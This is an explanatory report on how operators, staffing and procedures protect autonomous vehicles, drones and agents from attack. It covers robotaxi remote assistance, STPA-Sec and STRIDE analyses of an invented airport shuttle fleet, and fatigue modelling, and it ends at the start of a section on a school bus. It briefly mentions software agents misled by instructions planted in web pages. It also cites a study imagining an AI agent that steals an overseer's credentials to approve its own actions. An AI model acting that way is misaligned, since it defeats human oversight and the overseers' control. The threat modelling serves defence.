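# How operators and organisational procedures protect autonomous systems from attack

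## Autonomous systems, the threats to them and the people who run them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, survey drones, crewless ships and software agents that write code or book travel. All of them need people to resolve cases the system cannot handle, repair it, update its software, watch for intruders and decide when to switch it off. An operator is a person who supervises, assists or controls such a system during use. The operating company is the organisation that runs the system and employs or contracts its operators.

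Attackers can target an autonomous system or the people who run it. Encryption, tamper-resistant hardware and software that cross-checks sensors protect the machine. The rest of the protection depends on how the organisation assigns jobs, who may give which command, how many people are on shift, what they have practised, and what written procedures require them to do when something looks wrong. These arrangements can stop some attacks that no technical measure will stop, but they can also fail. Much of the evidence on how they fail comes from accidents and outages that did not involve an attack.

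### A robotaxi fleet and the people around it

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is a good example because it has publicly described its staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. The fleet then had about 3,000 cars and gave 400,000 rides a week. In November 2026 Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

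A ratio like that is workable only because the assistants respond to requests rather than watch the cars. They provide remote assistance, which means sending advice or answers to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere controls the vehicle's movement directly. A car that meets something ambiguous sends a request, a free assistant answers it, and the assistant then returns to the pool. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from a driverless-truck company, describes much the same division of labour, in which the specialist makes suggestions and the truck acts on them only if it can do so safely.

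Waymo's reply to the senator gives more detail about who does what. About half of its assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines, where vendor companies help to supervise them. Their work ranges from easy requests about whether a cabin is empty or clean to harder ones for a path around an obstacle. A senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles collisions. But these assistants are a small share of the people who can affect a car. The last column of the table below is a guess at what an attacker would want from each job, not a record of attacks.

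| People | What they can do to the fleet | What an attacker would want |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants | Answer assistance requests, suggest paths | A logged-in account |
| Event Response Team | Deal with collisions, police, riders and tow trucks | Cooperation in a false emergency |
| Field and depot staff | Fetch stranded cars; clean, charge and guard them | Time alone with a parked car |
| Maintenance workers | Replace and adjust parts | A tampered part, or access to diagnostic tools |
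| Security analysts | Watch logins and network traffic | Delay, or a flood of false alarms |
| Managers | Set staffing and permissions, suspend service | A hurried exception to a rule |
| Suppliers | Provide staff, parts, software and connections | A trusted route into the company |
| Passengers | Choose destinations, occupy the cabin, call for help | A seat in the car |
| Police and emergency crews | Direct traffic by hand, close roads, open doors | A uniform to imitate |

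The people who retrieve and repair vehicles are easy to forget, but *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (Alexander, Herbert and Kelly) includes both among the human roles that a safety analysis must cover. Whatever brings an aircraft down, retrieving it can be dangerous. The paper mentions a British Army officer who died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed drone.

The company neither hires nor trains passengers or police. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a Los Angeles man who fell asleep during a ride and woke to firefighters opening the door. No attacker was involved, but a malicious caller could presumably have firefighters sent to a robotaxi in the same way.

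One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the car followed the officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. The other recall followed eleven incidents in about six weeks in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then took all its cars off freeways nationwide. Again, no attack was involved. But the withdrawal was a fleet-wide command, an instruction that affects many vehicles at once, and an intruder who could issue one would not need to attack cars individually.

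### The main attacks, and which of them people can stop

An attacker might spoof the sensors, cut or capture the data link, steal an account, tamper with the software, physically obstruct the vehicle or impersonate someone. People can do a great deal about some of these attacks and almost nothing about others, and much of the difference comes from how quickly they must respond. Waymo reports that assistance requests take seconds to answer on average, and a car at 65 miles per hour covers almost 90 metres in three seconds. Security analysts are slower still. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, point out that a security operations centre, where analysts monitor many systems at once, needs a stable connection, must sort a huge volume of data and may take days or weeks to handle an incident. They want each vehicle to have its own automatic response,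 with the centre as a further layer of defence.

Spoofing means sending false signals or data that the receiver accepts as real. False satellite positions are the usual example. The danger depends on what the vehicle is doing at the time. Hamad and Steinhorst contrast a parked car with one on a highway. An attacker can also delay a message without changing its content, so that machines relying on its timestamp fall out of sync. An assistant won't spot this on a camera feed, so the vehicle has to catch it by comparing one source of data with another. People can notice afterwards that several cars reported the same impossible position, and pull the fleet out of the area. Software agents face a similar attack from web pages or e-mails containing planted instructions, and there too the damage may be complete before anyone looks.

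A cut data link need not be dangerous in itself. Several of the companies told Markey that when their vehicles cannot continue a trip, they can reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop, without help. People are needed later to collect the cars. Cryptography is the main defence against attackers who try to capture the link and send commands over it. May Mobility's reply describes connections in which client and vehicle must both prove their identity, controls that block expired commands, and a dedicated operations centre that monitors the traffic.

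A stolen account gets around the cryptography because the commands come from a genuine login. Procedures for deciding who gets an account, what it can do and how quickly it is closed therefore matter much more here. The companies' last defence is that the vehicle rejects unsafe advice. Senator Markey's office doubts that it always does, citing a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car. No attacker was reported in that incident, but if an honest assistant's bad answer can get past the vehicle's checks, an intruder's can too.

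Tampered software is harder for operators to detect. *Experiences of main risks and mitigation in autonomous transport systems* (Johnsen, Hoem and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier research on cars, which found that an intruder could override the driver, disable the brakes and plant code that erases all evidence of itself after a crash. The organisation can intervene earlier, when it decides who may release updates and how soon to install patches. This is a large task because, according to Hamad and Steinhorst, an autonomous vehicle has 70 to 100 control units running over 100 million lines of code, with many companies involved. They also cite the WannaCry ransomware, which spread through a vulnerability that already had a patch.

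People are the main defence against physical obstruction. St. Olav Hospital in Norway has used robot carts since 2006 to move food, medicine, clothes and garbage. Johnsen and colleagues found that parked bicycles and pallets cluttered the carts' route, and that operators at first spent a great deal of time clearing it. The carts also ran into forklifts, because the carts' laser sensors registered the free space underneath, until the hospital hung a black rubber skirt there. These problems were accidental, but an attacker could block the route with just a pallet, and someone would have to go down to the basement to move it.

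Impersonation works mainly by deceiving people. For example, a caller may pose as a mechanic who cannot log in, or a man in a reflective vest may wave a car into a side street. Strong authentication helps against the caller but not the man in the vest. In the office, at least, staff can defend against impersonation by following a procedure for checking a caller's identity, even when the caller is in a hurry.

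### How people, rules and technology fail together

WannaCry's infection of unpatched computers was a socio-technical failure, meaning that people, rules and technology caused it together, rather than any single faulty part or person. Three ideas from the study of accidents help explain how such failures happen.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about industrial process plants, starts from designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest, and loses the easy daily work that kept their skills fresh. When the operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled than average but are likely to be less skilled.

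Watching is not a simple job either. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happened. An alarm can watch the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a later paper with the same main title, credits Bainbridge with foreseeing problems that later caused incidents and accidents, and considers the ironies still unresolved.

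Waymo's arrangement avoids the half-hour problem because nobody has to watch a car that is driving normally, but the car must detect its own difficulties. If a car is spoofed and its software detects nothing ambiguous, it sends no request for assistance and nobody checks it. An assistant who has answered thousands of genuine requests about double-parked vans has also had no practice with deceptive ones.

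In the model of the psychologist James Reason (2000), slips and violations by the people on the spot combine with latent conditions, which are weaknesses left by earlier decisions that do no harm until other events expose them. For example, different suppliers had automated the doors and elevators that the hospital carts used, and software updates sometimes left these unresponsive to the carts. On occasion a cart locked an elevator that staff needed for a critical patient. Johnsen and colleagues concluded that someone must test every update against the whole collection of machines. No attacker was involved, but one who controlled a supplier's updates could have exploited the same gap. In Reason's model, latent conditions exist beforehand, so a company can find and repair them before they cause harm.

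Reason pictured defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes line up. The model needs adjusting for attacks, because attackers search for holes deliberately. If three independent defences each fail one time in a hundred, all three will fail together by chance one time in a million. That figure no longer applies once an attacker has found a hole in each defence, because the attacker will then get through all three at the first attempt.

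Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a regulator, gives commands to a process, receives feedback about it and acts on a model of its current state. Accidents happen when this loop fails to keep the process within safe limits, which can happen even when every component works as its designer intended. In the collision at the intersection, the officer was a controller, the hand signals were commands, and the channel between officer and car failed briefly. Asking what the car should do when a controller disappears from view is more useful than asking whether the officer or the camera was at fault. The attacks also disrupt this loop. Spoofing falsifies the feedback, a stolen account falsifies the commands, and jamming removes both.

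Alexander and colleagues think this kind of whole-system model has the advantage of largely avoiding the awkward question of whether the operator is inside or outside "the system", since people and machines alike have responsibilities and limits. The drawback is that few engineers have the breadth to build one. Their simpler alternative is to analyse the machine together with one responsible operator, though they concede that this pushes a company towards placing blame in a single place. It also suits a fleet with 70 assistants on duty and nine kinds of people around it poorly.

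### The operator as weakest link, and as the part that copes

Many security rules are based on the view that operators are the weakest link because they believe fraudulent callers, reuse passwords and let strangers in. On this view, a company should automate what it can, write procedures for the rest, limit what each account can do and check that everyone complies. James Reason called the corresponding view of accidents the person approach, and contrasted it with a system approach, which aims to change the conditions in which people work.

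The rival view is that operators keep the system safe when something happens that its designers did not foresee. Alexander and colleagues call it "quite wrong" to see operators as mere followers of procedures, because following a real procedure takes a good deal of interpretation. They also report a stronger claim from resilience engineering, that complex systems stay safe only through improvisation beyond what any procedure could cover. On this view, a company should give operators information, practice, time and the authority to depart from procedures. Bainbridge had already remarked that it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

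Both views can be taken too far. Alexander and colleagues warn against answering every hazard with "the operator will prevent that". On the other side, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's irony to argue that the standard remedies for human error (training, procedures, design and automation) can each worsen the problem they were meant to solve. In practice companies mix the two views. Waymo immediately decertifies an assistant who makes a mistake and requires retraining. Aurora investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or processes, but it also gives its specialists no way to drive a truck.

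Deciding how far operators may improvise is harder for attacks than for accidents, because the freedom that lets an operator rescue a stranded passenger also lets them grant an impersonator's request. It therefore seems sensible to set strict rules for anything that grants access or moves a vehicle, and to leave people free to question, delay and report requests. Delay still carries a risk, because the attacker may want the fleet to stop.

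### Research on the organisational side

Most research on protecting autonomous systems focuses on the machines. An exception is TAS-S, a British programme on the security of autonomous systems, in which sociologists, lawyers and psychologists at Lancaster and Cranfield universities studied the people and organisations involved. One theme of its *Research Strand 3*, led by Lisa Dorn at Cranfield, was how people change their behaviour around autonomous systems. Another was ethics and governance. A third, "Organizational Socio-Technical Mitigation", was how a company's data management, contracts and daily practice must adapt, including when public bodies hand work to private firms. The team ran workshops and interviews with partner organisations. It worked with National Highways, which runs England's motorways, to examine connected and autonomous vehicles, autonomous construction machinery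 and supply chains.

*Towards human centred threat assessment*, by May-Chahal, Deville and colleagues, concludes that threat assessments miss risks when they assume users don't change, because users adapt to a system over time in ways that can compromise its security. It also concludes that holding knowledge in separate departments makes it harder for an organisation to adapt as the technology and its surroundings change. The paper states this finding in a single line, with no count of organisations or incidents to support it. Workshops are also better evidence of how staff understand their problems than of how often attacks succeed, so the finding is a plausible warning more than a measured effect.

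The warning would apply to a robotaxi fleet. Suppose that remote assistants notice odd requests from one neighbourhood, a mechanic finds a sensor slightly out of place on two cars, and a security analyst sees a supplier's account log in at night. Each observation has an innocent explanation, and each goes into a different department's records. May-Chahal and colleagues call for new professional roles, and one of these could involve reading all three departments' records.

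## Finding where people and procedures can fail

Reading all three departments' records reveals a weakness only after it has left traces. A company can also look for weaknesses on paper, before the first vehicle runs. STPA-Sec is a method for doing this that analyses people and machines together. It is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which applies Leveson's view of safety as a control problem.

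Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, argued that security analysts should begin with the losses an organisation cannot accept, then ask what in its structure would let the system get into a state that an attacker could exploit. Analysts usually begin instead with who might attack and by what route. An airport decides who can send a shuttle across a road, but it has little control over who wants to disrupt it. Young and Leveson intended the analysis for a team of security specialists, operations staff and people who know the industry.

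The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, draws a diagram of who controls what, and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. It then works out how an attacker could cause each unsafe command and writes constraints to prevent it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives detailed instructions, which the following example applies to an invented fleet.

### Forty shuttles and four operators

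Suppose an airport runs 40 driverless shuttles between its terminals, car parks and car-hire centre. Their route crosses a service road that baggage tugs and fire engines use. When a shuttle meets something it cannot interpret, it stops and sends an assistance request with camera pictures. One of four operators looks at the pictures and answers "hold", "reroute" or "proceed".

"Proceed" allows the shuttle to pass whatever stopped it. The shuttle still steers and brakes on its own, but while the permission lasts, it moves forward slowly and ignores the object the operator marked as harmless. A duty manager sets the rosters and closes roads.

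The team lists three losses: someone dies or is hurt, vehicles or buildings suffer damage, or passengers miss flights because the service stops. It then lists hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Four will do here:

- a shuttle moves into space that a person or vehicle occupies;
- a shuttle blocks an emergency route;
- a shuttle enters a closed area;
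- so many shuttles stand still that the service fails.

A tired operator or a failed brake does not belong on the list of hazards, because each is a cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that teams naming causes this early tend to overlook less obvious ones.

The next step is to draw who controls what. The duty manager goes above the operators, the operators above the driving software, and the software above the motors and brakes. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The drawing shows who can give a command, which does not mean that the command will be obeyed.

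Leveson and Thomas point out that the drawing alone sometimes exposes a flaw, such as a person who can give a command but lacks the information to choose it safely. In the shuttle fleet, operators can send a shuttle over the service road, but the airfield controller reports closures by telephone to the duty manager, and nobody has arranged to tell the operators.

### "Proceed" under four headings

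An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The context matters because no designer would include a command that was always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas say there are only four types: the command is not given, is given wrongly, is given at the wrong time, or is stopped too soon or applied too long.

The first possible failure is that nobody gives the command. For example, a shuttle might stop on the service road for a drifting plastic bag and block a fire engine because no operator responds. An attacker could prevent operators from responding by jamming the link or by entering wrong passwords until their accounts lock. Overloading the operators may be easier. If all 40 shuttles request help at once, each operator has ten requests, and at 30 seconds each the last shuttle waits five minutes. In *Keeping the human element to secure autonomous shipping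 operations*, Meland, Nesheim and Rødseth name exhausting the staff as a possible goal of an attack on remote operations. Their case study covered planned autonomous operations on European waterways, so this is a forecast rather than a count of attacks.

An operator can wrongly give "proceed" in several ways. They may approve a path that has a person on it or leads into a closed area, or answer for shuttle 14 while looking at pictures from shuttle 41. The permission may also cover 200 metres when only 20 are clear. An intruder with a stolen account could do any of these on purpose. An attacker without an account could replay an old picture of an empty road, or phone the control room posing as the airfield controller and report that the road has reopened. Operators can also make the mistake without an attacker, as a Waymo assistant did in a case involving a school bus in Austin.

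An attacker can also delay a correct answer until it is out of date. Suppose an operator sees an empty service road and approves, but an attacker holds the message back for eight seconds. In that time, a baggage tug travelling at 20 km/h covers 44 metres. Checking who sent the message will not help, because the message is genuine. An attacker who can delay messages can also reorder them, so that a "hold" meant to cancel a "proceed" arrives first and has no effect.

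The heading "stopped too soon or applied too long" is only for commands that have a duration. "Proceed" has a duration here because the permission stays open. If the designers had made it a single click with a separate "cancel", the team would leave this heading blank and consider a late or missing "cancel" instead.

If the operator's permission ends too soon, the shuttle is left halfway across the service road. If it lasts too long, the shuttle can treat the next object, perhaps a suitcase, as the harmless bag it has already passed. An attacker who cuts the link to the operator will strand the shuttle on the road if the design ends the permission when the link is lost, and will otherwise stop the operator from withdrawing a mistaken approval. The designers can avoid both problems by keeping each permission short and letting a shuttle start across only when it can finish without further help.

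### From causes to constraints

The team asks why each unsafe control action would happen. The reason may lie in what the operator believes, the procedure they follow, the feedback that reaches the control room, or the path from the command to the wheels. At each of these points, the team also asks whether an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read the information. The last part of that path matters because a shuttle might also move when no operator has sent a command.

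Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes, since a list doesn't show how they combine. For the shuttles, a full scenario might begin at 07:40, when someone sets traffic cones across a junction outside Terminal 2. Within ten minutes, 30 shuttles are waiting. A caller gives the name of a real airfield controller, says a contractor left the cones behind, and asks the operators to let everything through. One operator has eight requests open, has already approved the same cones four times, and approves them again without enlarging the picture. By now a crew has arrived to repair a drain behind the cones. Every component has worked as designed, and the attacker has not broken any encryption.

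The team reverses the finding to get its constraint, which is that an operator must not approve a path on which a person is standing. The shuttle's own sensors would probably stop it in time, but Leveson and Thomas require a team to keep a finding even when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails too. The team then decides how to enforce each constraint. The fleet and the figures in the table are invented.

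| "Proceed" is | Finding | How an attacker could cause it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A shuttle blocks the service road and nobody answers | Obstruct a junction that every shuttle passes | Staffing need: a fifth trained person joins when more than eight requests are waiting |
| Not given | Operators cannot log in | Enter wrong passwords until the accounts lock | Technical limit: wrong passwords from outside never lock the control-room desks |
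| Given wrongly | Operator approves a path with a person on it | Replay an old picture | Technical limit: the system accepts no approval unless the picture has a verified time less than two seconds old |
| Given wrongly | Operator approves a path into a closed road | Phone in as the airfield controller | Rule: call the controller back on the listed number before treating a road as open |
| Given wrongly | A tired operator stops looking closely | Keep placing small obstructions all shift | Staffing need: a relief operator, so that nobody answers requests for more than two hours without a break |
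| Given at the wrong time | Approval arrives after traffic has returned | Delay the message | Technical limit: an approval expires after three seconds |
| Stopped too soon | Shuttle halts on the service road | Cut the link during the crossing | Technical limit: a shuttle starts across only if it can finish without further permission |
| Applied too long | Shuttle disregards the next object | Block the operator's withdrawal | Technical limit: a permission ends after 20 metres |

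These measures affect one another, so the team has to repeat the analysis after choosing them. For example, a call-back takes perhaps a minute, and shuttles queue while the operator makes it, so the rule against impersonators increases the staffing need in the first row.

### STRIDE and the overseer

The attacks in the table's third column came from imagination, and STPA-Sec gives limited help in identifying them. According to *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022), STPA-Sec uses no threat model, but a team can add the threats it finds with STRIDE. STRIDE, a checklist published at Microsoft in 1999, stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Engineers normally apply it to the parts of a computer system.

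In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, model human oversight of an AI system as if it were a computer application in which the overseer is one of the processes. They trace the data that pass between the overseer, the AI system, its users, the overseer's support software, management and an outside advisory board. They mark each place where data cross from one level of authority to another, and name three entry points to examine closely: the users' login, the overseers' login and management's access.

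The list of things to protect includes the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ditz and colleagues add four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier research. Overseers must understand the system, be able to intervene in it, control their own actions and want to do the job properly. These conditions make the method useful for people as well as software. For example, a bribe stops an overseer from wanting to do the job properly, even though no password has been compromised.

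In the table below, the middle column applies each threat to the airport, and the right-hand column gives the mitigations that Ditz and colleagues propose. "Transparency" here means keeping records of what the system contains and how it works, including an inventory of its software components. A red team is an independent group that imitates attackers.

| Threat | Example in the shuttle fleet | Proposed mitigations |
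|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone logs in with an operator's password | Training against social engineering, encryption, intrusion detection |
| Tampering | Someone alters the software that displays camera pictures | Transparency, red teams |
| Repudiation | A bribed operator approves a path and deletes the record | Training against coercion and bribery, transparency, red teams |
| Information disclosure | Someone intercepts cabin video | Encryption |
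| Denial of service | Someone floods the control room's network | Network management, intrusion detection |
| Elevation of privilege | Altered driving software gains the power to override "hold" | Red teams, transparency |

Ditz and colleagues also consider the AI system itself as an attacker, which the shuttle example left out. A software agent with access to badly secured tools might obtain an overseer's credentials and approve its own actions. Their worked example, a system that helps doctors read eye scans, includes a cruder attack. A patient left alone in the consulting room plugs a device that looks like a USB stick into the doctor's computer, and the device types commands. A visitor left alone in a control room could do the same.

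The mitigations are less thorough than the list of threats. Part of the discussion of repudiation assumes that an overseer can alter the logs, but none of the six general mitigations removes that ability or requires a second person's approval or more staff. Ditz and colleagues call their list of mitigations a minimal set.

### Workload, fatigue and loss of awareness

STRIDE does not distinguish between an operator at the start of a quiet shift and the same operator six hours into an attack, and the shuttle table barely does. Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026), in *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure*, try to include this difference in the analysis. They use CAIRIS, an open-source program that links tasks, threats, hazards and requirements so that an analyst can trace each requirement to its reason.

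The analysts break the operator's job into small tasks and record the decisions each requires. They add performance shaping factors, such as workload, fatigue and time pressure. Then they compare normal operation, operation during a cyberattack and prolonged operation under attack. As the attack continues, workload and fatigue rise and the operator's awareness of the situation falls. The analysts judge which mistakes become more likely, connect each mistake to an unsafe control action and write a requirement to prevent it. They avoid numerical probabilities, which is sensible given how little data exists.

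In the main example, an operator faces many alarms at once, and security alerts look the same as routine ones. The operator may misread the pattern and fail to start the incident response in time. The system must therefore rank security alerts by priority, give them distinct colours and make the operator acknowledge them. In another example, fatigue makes people set access controls wrongly, so the system must use confirmation prompts and automatically check configuration changes. In a third, time pressure makes people skip escalating a problem, so the system must escalate any alert that stays unresolved beyond a set time.

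The automatic remedies seem more reliable than the prompts. Requiring an acknowledgement gives an overloaded operator one more click, and tired people learn to click through confirmations. For the shuttles, this kind of analysis might lead to a rule that once five requests are waiting, further shuttles wait in a lay-by, so that an attacker can no longer control how fast the operators have to work.

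Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, paid a supplier for a CAIRIS prototype along these lines and tried it on a fictional case, an app plug-in for tracking drones that carry ammunition, batteries and medicine to troops. Dstl's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) reports that the supplier had a month but spent only about a week on the case, and produced 23 human-factors and safety requirements and 8 security requirements. Dstl had listed the points that the requirements should cover. The supplier's requirements covered all of the points on organisation, half of those on training and on personnel, and none on military doctrine. Several requirements concerned the drone rather than the plug-in, including one for detecting false GPS signals. Dstl recommends passing such findings to whoever is responsible for the wider system, since they might otherwise get lost.

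Dstl prohibited collecting data from human participants for the demonstration, so the analysts drew the entries on fatigue and workload from published material and their own judgement.

### What each method misses

STPA-Sec is most useful when every part of a system works and the result is still dangerous. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis of In-vehicle Diagnostic and Software* (2020) describes it as strong on socio-technical causes, compared with CHASSIS, a method that follows flows of information and the actions of possible attackers. When Wei and Madnick applied both methods to over-the-air software updates for cars, STPA-Sec identified more hazards, but CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle.

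*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), which reports that result, also lists as a weakness that STPA-Sec supports only security goals that affect safety. This depends partly on which losses the team chooses to list, and Leveson and Thomas include the loss of sensitive information among their examples. But such losses are easy to forget. The shuttle team listed injury, damage and missed flights, so nothing in its table protects the cabin video. Applying STRIDE revealed that problem immediately.

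STRIDE has no category for mistakes by an honest operator who has ten requests open, so the methods work better together. An MIT thesis, *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems* (2019), added attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps, and found that they helped structure the scenarios. A small operating company could reasonably start with STPA-Sec, check each line of the resulting diagram against the STRIDE list, and study fatigue and workload in detail only for the few commands that can hurt someone.

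Changes in behaviour after deployment are harder to catch, because all these analyses describe the work as the company expects people to do it. May-Chahal and colleagues warn that users adapt to a system. After six months in which nearly every obstruction has been a bag or a cone, the shuttle operators will probably judge from the small picture. They may also share a login and call the controller back on whatever number is on the sticky note.

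Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to look for procedures that become inadequate over time, and Ditz and colleagues advise more threat modelling once oversight is in operation. The CAIRIS work covers how people's performance declines during an attack, but not how habits form over months. A team can only guess before launch which shortcuts people will take, so someone has to sit in the control room afterwards, see which ones they actually take and reopen the analysis.

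### When safety and security teams disagree

Safety and security specialists can want opposite things from the same command. Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues write in *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors* that strong authentication may delay a person who has to act quickly to prevent an accident, while a safety mechanism, such as a fail-safe state or remote access for maintenance, may give an attacker another way in. At the airport, a button that stops every shuttle without a fresh login lets an operator act quickly when a child runs into the road, but an intruder could also use it to shut down the service.

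Software updates cause similar disputes. Menon and Vidalis note that continual patching, a security requirement, can appear to conflict with safety engineering. The IET, a British engineering institution, says in its code of practice that cyber security keeps changing while safety analysis is static. The safety team's approval of version 5 of the shuttle software does not automatically extend to version 6. The safety team may want three weeks to test the new version, while the security team wants to install it tonight to close a known hole. The airport might keep the shuttles off the service road until the tests are complete, but it should agree on that before such a dispute arises.

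Human-factors and security experts may not notice that they disagree. In Dstl's trial, there was occasional confusion over how each group would interpret the word "risk". The IET also lists the lack of a common language as a problem, along with the difference between numerical and qualitative estimates of likelihood. STPA-Sec helps somewhat, because both teams start from the same list of losses. The CAIRIS prototype has a separate class of requirement for recording trade-offs, but a manager still has to decide which loss matters more.

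### Evidence that the analyses prevent incidents

None of these works reports that an organisation had fewer incidents after using one of the methods. Leveson and Thomas make the strongest claims, writing that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They add that in some comparisons the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause.

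That is good evidence that the method finds causes, but it comes from the method's developers and concerns accidents more than attacks. Finding more scenarios also does not by itself prevent them. A long list may even do harm if the company runs out of money before it addresses the most important scenarios.

The evidence for the other methods is weaker. Ditz and colleagues leave the effectiveness of their mitigations to future research. Thron and colleagues describe their framework as a proof of concept and plan to test it in real operations. They write that the prototype made late redesign less likely, but they base this on one requirements document for an unbuilt system.

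A single company may never learn from incident counts whether STPA-Sec helps, because a fleet of 40 shuttles could go years without an attack whether or not anyone had analysed it. A more practical test would be to have two teams analyse the same fleet, with only one using STPA-Sec. A red team could then attack the fleet, and the airport could count how many of the successful attacks each team had foreseen.

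## Deciding who may command the system and who answers for its security

The airport's four operators could answer "hold", "reroute" or "proceed", and the analysis took those commands as given. Deciding which commands operators can give is a security decision, because an intruder who steals an operator's account can do whatever the operator could. The letters that seven companies sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026 describe three levels of authority. At the first, the operator can only advise a vehicle that does its own driving. At the second, the operator can also order it to make a small movement, and at the third, the operator can drive it.

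### Advice, small movements and remote driving

Aurora's remote specialists can advise its trucks but cannot drive them. Interiano pointed out that the trucks have no remote controls for outsiders to use. If no specialist answers a truck's request, the truck pulls over. An attacker with a stolen account could give bad suggestions or ignore requests, which might strand some trucks. To steer a truck, the attacker would have to change its software, which is much harder.

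Remote assistants who only give "advice" can still influence how a vehicle moves. May Mobility's assistants can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour, and Motional's can suggest two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car struck a child, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB, the US transport safety board. An intruder using an assistant's account could move a car the same way if its software accepted the route.

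The intruder could not easily choose which car to connect to. Waymo's software passes each car's request for help to an available assistant, and Tesla's operators connect only to vehicles that internal software assigns to them. An accomplice could use a few traffic cones to make a particular car request help, but with about 70 Waymo assistants on duty, the request would probably reach an honest one.

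Waymo also has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to drive forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. An intruder with access to one of these team members' accounts might move a car towards someone standing on the shoulder, but slowly enough for most people to step away.

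Tesla gives its operators the most authority. According to its letter, they can nudge the car forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. As a last resort, they may also drive the car themselves. They can take over only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says that direct control can start only from a standstill. Tesla says direct control lets operators promptly move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or field worker.

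The speed limits provide much of the protection. Collision energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 10 mph has 25 times the energy it has at 2 mph, but only about a fortieth of what it has at 65 mph. Low speed also makes delays on the link less dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 27 centimetres at 2 mph. A company should enforce the limit in the vehicle, because an intruder in the control-room software could remove a limit that exists only there.

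Electrek (2026) reported three Tesla crashes with a remote operator in control. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. The operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. The third crash was in Houston. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that the cars in the first two crashes carried no passengers.

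In these accidents, the car's checks did not stop an authorised person from steering it into a fixed object, so a thief using the same account could presumably do so deliberately. Both reported speeds were under Tesla's limit. A collision at eight mph could badly injure a pedestrian.

Someone who steals an account might do more harm by unlocking the doors and changing the destination than by driving the car, because they could deliver a passenger to a place they choose. A company listing what each account can do should therefore include commands that have nothing to do with steering. It should also list fleet-wide commands separately, since a person who helps one car round a double-parked van does not need to be able to stop 3,000 cars.

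Aurora's approach may not suit every company, because a vehicle that nobody can move remotely stays where it is until someone arrives, which helps an attacker who wants to block a tunnel. Giving remote staff stronger commands reduces the harm from obstruction but increases the harm an attacker can do with a stolen account. Waymo's compromise seems sensible because it gives the strongest command only to a small senior team, for one situation, at walking pace or less. The rules for vetting that team and protecting its logins then matter more than the rules for other staff.

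### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. Waymo pointed to a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Motional wrote that its vehicle will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path.

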